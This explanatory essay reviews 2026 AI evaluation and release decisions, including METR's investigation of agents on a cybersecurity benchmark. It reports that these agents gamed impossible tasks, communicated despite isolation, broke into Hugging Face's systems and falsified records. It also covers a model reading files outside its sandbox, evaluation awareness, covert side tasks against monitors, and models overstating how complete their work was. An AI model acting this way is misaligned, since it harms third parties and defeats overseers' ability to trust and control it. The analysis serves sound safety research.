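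A rate below 0.01% per completion can still add up, because an agent may need hundreds of completions for one long task. If a task takes 200, and each carries an independent risk of 0.01%, something will go wrong in about 2% of tasks. The true risk per completion may be lower, since Anthropic gives only an upper limit. It may also be higher, because the checks can miss cases. If they catch half of all cases, the real rate is twice the recorded rate.

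Monitoring is still valuable because it covers situations that nobody thought to test. Anthropic spent 24 hours testing Mythos Preview for dangerous behaviour before letting staff use it widely as an agent, but the most worrying behaviours appeared only later, in monitored use. Anthropic says the tests missed them because the investigator model had trouble simulating very long sessions, the behaviours were rare, and a small group of testers couldn't match the variety of the staff's work.

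Outside testers can find behaviour that both methods miss. One of Anthropic's partners found that Fable 5.1 had read files outside its test environment in one of thousands of trials. When the partner searched its older records, it found that Fable 5 had done the same without anyone noticing. Anthropic rates the incident as minor because the model didn't hide its actions and changed nothing outside the test.

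### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of serious misbehaviour took place during a capability test. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, and some agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did.

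About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. About 700 later took part in the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, and some took part despite recognising that the attack was outside their task.

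Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. This was too much for three people to read, so they used other AI agents for most of the analysis. METR warns that these other agents made errors, some of which the team was slow to notice. About 7% of the transcripts also contained records that the agents under study had falsified, apparently as small experiments.

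The investigation proves that such an incident can happen and describes how this one unfolded, but it doesn't show how often to expect one. OpenAI selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the attack or of the message board that the agents had set up, so they can't be used to estimate a rate. The team couldn't rerun the main model under other conditions. It also agreed with OpenAI not to investigate how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. METR adds that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders influenced some judgement calls in the drafting, though it stands by its conclusions.

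Still, the case makes two of the audit's blind spots look serious, since it involved impossible tasks and large numbers of agents working together.

### Agents in teams

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that behave well alone also behave well together, using five Claude models and no hostile agents. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. These goals conflict because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each brings the average cost across all 100 to at least $1,080.

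Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent gave each of eight programmer agents one part. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases detected was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer therefore couldn't have predicted a team's behaviour from the results of a single agent using the same model, or from a team's results on another task.

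Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term psychologists use when bystanders each expect somebody else to help. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem if they discovered it. In the sepsis task, the single agent scored 24 points higher on average across the models, but only 4 points higher after a statistical adjustment for these three behaviours.

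The adjustment can't prove the explanation, because runs in which agents tested more may have differed in other ways. An experiment provides stronger evidence for it. When the manager made one agent responsible for the whole system's safety and wrote down the safety requirements, teams did about as well as single agents on the sepsis task. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. In the news task, the link with responsibility was clear for only one model.

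The teams had to sacrifice one goal or the other, and Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the right one, so a lower safety score in this study does not by itself show deception or bad intent. But a hospital would want to know that splitting up the work could make the program miss many more patients, which a test of the model on its own would not reveal.

### Models that recognise a test

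Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Some models mention it in their reasoning, but others may recognise a test without writing about it. To look for such cases, Anthropic translated Mythos Preview's internal activity into words, using transcripts from its automated audit that did not openly mention testing. It found signs of awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, mostly not mentioned in the text. In about 2,700 turns from real programming work by staff, it found signs in seven, or 0.3%.

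The rate of awareness also depends on whether one counts turns or conversations. Only 7.6% of turns showed awareness, but about 29% of conversations contained some unspoken awareness. The audit also isn't directly comparable with real use, because it includes many dramatic, high-stakes scenes. Similar scenes in real life might also make the model suspect a test.

To find out whether awareness affects behaviour, the company suppressed the internal patterns associated with it in an early version of the model. Misbehaviour in the audit then rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with misuse. Deception and attempts to gain power changed little. Suppressing unrelated patterns had less effect, so interference in general doesn't explain the result. Audit scores therefore probably make the model look somewhat better behaved than it is, but even with the patterns suppressed, it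 misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did normally.

Awareness of being tested doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. In some transcripts of an early version of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found signs that the model took a situation for a test of whether it would refuse, and it complied anyway. A model may do something it would otherwise avoid if the situation seems fake and the action therefore harmless. The test would then make the model look less safe than it is, unless the model also mistakes real situations for tests, in which case the consequences could be serious.

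A single figure for evaluation awareness can mislead. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that models express different kinds of thoughts about testing in their written reasoning, that these kinds affect behaviour differently, and that evaluators should report how common each one is. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes eight experiments on 37 open models from seven families. The internal signals of awareness persisted when the researchers reworded the prompts, which suggests that models respond to more than the typical format of a test. The paper concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless evaluators specify which kind of awareness they measured.

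## Release decisions that weigh several kinds of evidence

A developer has to decide what to do with a model even when the tests are incomplete. Throughout 2026, Anthropic repeatedly judged whether its newest model could automate AI research or greatly speed it up, and published its reasons. The company fears a feedback loop in which models help build better models until progress outpaces its methods of assessing and reducing risk.

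Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on catastrophic risks, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. If a model crosses one, the company must do more, such as write a detailed argument that it has the danger under control. In February, specialist teams tested Claude Opus 4.6 and wrote a report, another team criticised the report, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made the decision.

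### Sixteen employees and Opus 4.6

The threshold in February was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. The company had built research tasks to test for this, such as speeding up a program that trains a language model, and Opus 4.6 passed most of them. On a second set, modelled on projects by Anthropic's researchers, it scored 0.612, just above the pass mark of 0.6. It clearly failed at writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, where it passed 66% of the harder checks and needed 90%.

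Most of the tests no longer distinguished the model from a researcher, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked whether three months of work on the model's tools and harness could turn it into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. At first, eleven people called this unlikely, three called it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the three and the two, because several of them had given other answers that conflicted with these, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with help. All five turned out to have had an easier or different threshold in mind, or became more pessimistic on reflection, so the headline result was that none of the 16 thought the model could become a replacement within three months.

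The correction may well be right, and readers can judge it only because Anthropic published the first answers. But the company does not describe a similar conversation with the eleven doubters, some of whom may have had a higher threshold in mind, so the follow-up could only lower the count.

The sample was at least broader than in earlier surveys, which had concentrated on the heaviest users. It included people who maintain infrastructure. Their estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, and were more modest than the heavy users' estimates.

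Anthropic called its conclusion more tenuous than for any previous model. But it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold above which the policy requires one. The company would therefore have done much of the extra work even if the survey result was wrong.

### Why a pass proves less than a failure

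Anthropic had designed its research tasks to rule the ability out. A model that can't do most of them couldn't work as an entry-level researcher, so a low score would be strong evidence against it. A score above the mark would only call for a closer look. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, explains the difference:

odds after = odds before × P(result if able) / P(result if unable)

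Suppose there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a model can do the job. A model that can do the job would pass the test 95% of the time, and one that cannot would pass 50% of the time. A failure multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, which lowers the probability to about 2%. A pass multiplies them by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, which raises the probability to only 32%.

Models can get better at the test tasks without becoming able to do the whole job. Once a model that can't do the job passes 95% of the time, as often as one that can, a pass leaves the probability that a model can do the job at its initial 20%.

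Failing a task is strong evidence that a model lacks an ability only if a model with that ability would seldom fail, and capable models can fail often when elicitation is poor. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup on the kernel task. Opus 4.6 fell well short of that speedup in the standard harness and far exceeded it in the experimental one. A tester with only the standard harness would have wrongly concluded that the model could not match 40 hours of expert work on this task.

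Anthropic applies the same logic to its overall pace of progress. If progress hasn't sped up at all, the company can be reasonably sure that AI hasn't accelerated it. A speedup would still need investigation, since more staff or computing power could also cause it.

This argument has a gap, because a steady pace is compatible with a large contribution from AI if progress would otherwise have slowed down. In September Anthropic wrote that its use of recent models had been a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress. To rule out a large contribution, the company would need to know how fast it would have advanced without AI, which charts of past progress can't show.

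### Mythos Preview and the eighteen

By April Anthropic had a new version of its policy, with a different threshold for automated research. A model now crosses it if it could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. This is far more than replacing one beginner. "Below the threshold" in April therefore doesn't mean the same as it did in February. (The policy treats the danger of a misaligned model with access to sensitive systems separately, and Anthropic accepts that this danger already applies to several of its models.)

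Because the research tasks were saturated, the main remaining evidence was reports from Anthropic's own users and trends in capability. Anthropic describes the reports as inherently subjective and the trends as noisy and backward-looking.

In the April survey, one of 18 people thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance after three months of work on its harness. Anthropic didn't follow up on the answers this time. In total, 5 of 18 leaned towards yes, compared with 5 of 16 in the first answers about Opus 4.6. The published totals of 0 for Opus 4.6 and 1 for Mythos Preview suggest a slight rise, but the uncorrected answers suggest none. The groups and the wording of the questions differed somewhat, but the survey still isn't a sensitive measure, because its results hardly changed even though Mythos Preview was a much stronger model.

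Technical staff also estimated how much more they got done with Mythos Preview than with no AI, and the geometric mean of their answers was about four times as much. Anthropic nevertheless estimated that the model less than doubled the pace of overall progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale and extra research effort brings diminishing returns. It estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one staff reported.

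The company didn't publish its formula, but a simple one shows what the estimate implies. Suppose that

speedup of progress = (productivity gain)ᵉ

where e is a constant. If a 40-fold gain is needed for a doubling, then e is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds progress up by a factor of only 1.3. If e were 0.5, a fourfold gain would be enough for a doubling. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on a constant that outsiders can't check, as well as on self-reports that may be too high.

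Anthropic also had to explain the upward bend in its capability index. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and concluded that they had made those advances without significant help from AI. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the research is secret. It adds that the bend reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed, so any AI contribution would have come from earlier models.

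An external test supported part of this assessment. Anthropic's partner gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution depended on five insights. The model found four, and Opus 4.6 found two. An experienced engineer might have needed between several days and a week to find, test and apply those four. Mythos Preview missed the fifth partly because it ran out of time, but also because it judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. Employees had reported similar weaknesses in the survey, including poor taste and a failure to verify. The partner's test adds more evidence of these weaknesses than a nineteenth survey response would, because it came from outside the company and used a different task.

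Anthropic relied mainly on daily experience and judged Mythos Preview to be below the threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model. It withheld the model from the public for a different reason, the model's skill at discovering and exploiting security flaws, although the policy did not require that restriction.

### What part training loss plays

Anthropic doesn't cite a training loss among its published reasons for any of these decisions about AI research. The closest it comes is writing that early indications in Mythos Preview's training suggested very strong general capabilities, which led it to hold a 24-hour review before staff could use the model widely. Anthropic doesn't say what the indications were, so they could have been losses, benchmark scores of early snapshots or somebody's first impressions.

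Loss would suit that purpose quite well, since it is available early and doesn't have to be precise to justify a day's delay. It is much less useful for deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold, because nobody knows what loss a model would have when it could first replace a researcher.

### METR on Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1

In June METR (2026) tried to find the upper limit of Claude Mythos 5's abilities using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but couldn't. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR concluded that it would need to develop more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. It still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. The limited information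 that Anthropic had given METR also suggested that progress was roughly in line with the trend.

For Mythos 5.1, in September, Anthropic no longer ran its old research tasks. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's benchmark scores, questionnaire answers and interview, and added three tests of its own:

- *Budget NanoGPT Speedrun* is a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible.
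- *Sunlight* asks an agent to do open-ended research and write a report on it.
- *Language Model Conceptual Argumentation* tests conceptual reasoning, using a collection of rated arguments.

Mythos 5.1 did much better on the speedrun than Fable 5 and Opus 5. According to METR (2026), this was consistent with some skills relevant to AI research improving faster than the earlier trend, though the developer may have trained the models specifically for such tasks. Mythos 5.1 did worse than experts on the other two tests, which required more judgement.

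METR's explanation is that models are strongest where feedback is objective and plentiful. In the speedrun, an agent can change the program, run it and see at once whether it got faster. In much real research, feedback is sparser and more expensive, so researchers have to predict which experiments are worth running and find ways to check their own progress. METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably couldn't automate such projects but would noticeably speed up researchers.

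The employee METR interviewed had also noticed weak judgement, so the scores and the employee's impressions supported each other. Neither would have been convincing alone, because the employee could have been mistaken and the tests could have been poor. Two tests are still weak evidence for a conclusion about projects lasting weeks.

METR was also less independent than a government inspector would be. It wasn't paid, but it says Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR also used one other source of information that it couldn't disclose, and it wasn't checking whether Anthropic had complied with Anthropic's own threshold.

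Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again mostly from daily use. Its staff saw the model state guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerate how complete its work was and ignore key instructions. The company also saw no sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI. Anthropic removed many of the measures behind that finding from the public version of its August risk report, so outsiders can't examine them. The measures also lag, and the company admits it would struggle to detect a very recent acceleration.

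### When two findings count as one

How much should agreement between different pieces of evidence raise our confidence? Start again from odds of 1 to 4, and suppose that each of two findings is three times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. If the findings are independent, each triples the odds:

1/4 × 3 × 3 = 9/4, a probability of 69%

If the second finding only repeats the first, it adds nothing:

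1/4 × 3 = 3/4, a probability of 43%

Someone who mistakes a repetition for an independent finding will believe a claim that is more likely false than true.

Much of the evidence in these decisions overlaps. Anthropic calculates its capability index from benchmark scores, so citing both counts many of the same results twice. Most of METR's evidence on Mythos 5.1 came from Anthropic, and the employee it interviewed may well have known the model's benchmark results. A mistake in Anthropic's testing could therefore have affected much of this evidence, though not METR's own tests.

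While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug that had limited how much text some models could take in at once during its research tasks. It reran the tests for Opus 4.6, and the corrected scores didn't change its earlier decisions, but a single fault like this can distort many results.

Kinds of evidence also overlap, less obviously, when a model helps to produce the evidence about itself. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software used to evaluate the model and to analyse the results. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own assessment this way, but considered this danger small because it had found no sign that the model had coherent harmful goals. It also acknowledged that hurried staff might accept changes they don't fully understand.

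### Arguments built from claims

Such overlaps are easier to see in a structured safety argument, which divides an overall conclusion into claims and subclaims and lists the evidence for each. Engineers in nuclear power and other hazardous industries call this a safety case.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses eight main claims to assess the risk from misaligned models. The third is that severe misalignment pervading a model's behaviour, unknown to the company, is very unlikely. It has four supports:

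| Evidence | What Anthropic concludes about such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
| The particular training processes used for these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment | Unlikely |

None of the four lines of evidence supports "very unlikely" alone, so the overall claim depends on combining them and on how independent they are. The first and third probably overlap, because a developer tends to reuse training methods that seemed to work. The first and fourth could both fail if models behave better when they suspect a test, and Anthropic lists higher evaluation awareness than expected among its limitations.

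The structure also shows where new evidence belongs. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. On LinuxArena, which tests whether a model can complete hidden side tasks without being caught, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time with reasoning switched off and 13.9% with it on. Mythos Preview had succeeded 15% of the time in both settings, but against a weaker monitor. Anthropic concluded that the newer model wasn't significantly better at undermining the oversight in place at the time. It noted that the evidence in the table's fourth line had become somewhat weaker, since staff had used Mythos 5.1 for less time than Mythos 5. It left the main claim unchanged because the other evidence for it still held.

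A company may use its judgement to override even a detailed argument when it sets the final risk rating. In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after companies disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, although it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. Overriding them seems wise, because unexpected incidents are a reason to doubt the whole method of arguing, not only one claim.

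*Measurement to Meaning*, a 2025 paper by Olawale Salaudeen, Anka Reuel and colleagues, proposes a validity-centred framework for an earlier step, checking whether the evidence fits the claim at all. Evaluators first state what they want to conclude, then look for the kinds of validity that conclusion requires. Concluding that "this model solves our research tasks" requires little more than sound scoring, while concluding that "this model could replace our researchers" also requires that the tasks cover the important parts of the job and that success at them correlates with success in the job. Anthropic's experience suggests that this last condition failed, because models passed the tasks but still performed poorly as colleagues.

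Neither method supplies the probabilities. A well-organised safety case can still rest on one manager's opinion, but it lets a critic see which step depends on that opinion.

### The dispute over Mythos 5.2

On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which have the same weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports impressive feats, such as taking 30 hours to write out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. A saturated test would lead us to expect successes like these, since a program can verify each step. Anthropic again decided that the model hadn't crossed the threshold for automated research.

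The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that decisions about these thresholds remain "a function of vibes", with Anthropic gathering a lot of data and then going by feel. Mowshowitz thinks this usually leads to good decisions, and agrees with Anthropic that the model hadn't crossed the higher threshold for biological weapons. But Mowshowitz wants to know what higher score would have counted as crossing it, and doubts that the method would catch a sudden change in advance.

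The objection about AI research is more specific. In September, METR (2026) wrote that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results, but probably couldn't fully automate AI research. When METR published those observations in November, it referred readers to a newer assessment, dated 5 November and based on much more internal information. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in that assessment that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially by as much as 3.

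Anthropic's threshold for Mythos 5.1 had been a sustained doubling of the pace of progress, attributable to AI. An estimate of 1.9 is below that, but a range that reaches 3 doesn't rule out a doubling. What METR's factor measures is also debatable, because faster research work needn't bring equally fast progress. So the right decision depends partly on who has the burden of proof. Anthropic's decision is defensible if it has to act only when a doubling is more likely than not. If it has to act unless it can rule a doubling out, the figures Mowshowitz cites suggest it should have acted. When the company couldn't clearly rule out in February that its old threshold had been crossed, it cautiously wrote the sabotage report anyway.

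Anthropic has reasons for relying on impressions. When it introduced the survey, it argued that measuring real effects inside the company could be more efficient, and eventually more accurate, than building a fixed set of tasks. In April it added that models now do very well at work defined clearly enough to become a formal test. If so, their remaining weaknesses are mostly in work that is hard to turn into a test, and daily users are well placed to notice them. But Anthropic also counts its growing dependence on subjective judgement as a warning sign about its ability to keep risks low.

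These are good reasons to listen to staff, but they don't justify leaving the standard vague. For AI research, Anthropic has named two figures in advance, a doubling of progress and a score of at least 85% on its internal benchmark CoBench, so Mowshowitz's complaint about missing numbers applies better to biology. The problem for AI research is that the company measures its own progress, largely in private, and then decides how much uncertainty to accept.

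### Other ways to decide

The most obvious remedy is to let outsiders see more, as in METR's November assessment. Access matters more than independence alone. METR could say little about the speed of research inside Anthropic when it had only a few tests and an interview, but it could give an estimate when it had much more internal information. Outsiders would have more influence if the company could not edit what they publish, and if their estimate had some agreed effect on the decision.

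Harder tasks would let evaluators rule abilities out again for a while. But tasks that take an expert weeks are expensive to build and run, and the more closely they resemble research, the harder they are to grade automatically. CoBench avoids part of this problem by using problems that engineers have already solved, but it can't test whether a model would choose a worthwhile problem.

A randomised trial measures usefulness more directly than a survey does. Anthropic could randomly assign each of a team's projects to the newest model or an older one, then compare the results. Many developers in METR's second trial refused to work without any AI, but employees might more readily accept working with an older model. The trial would take weeks or months, and it would miss gains that come from using the new model across the whole company.

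Structured forecasting would cost less. The February survey was already a kind of forecast, because respondents judged what would be possible within three months, but nobody could score their answers without an agreed test of what counts as replacing a researcher. It would be better to have each person give a probability that the model will finish a named week-long project without help by a fixed date. The company could then record who had been right and give their judgement more weight next time. Forecasters can all be wrong in the same direction, as they were about the novices in the virus trial, but written forecasts at least allow them to find out.
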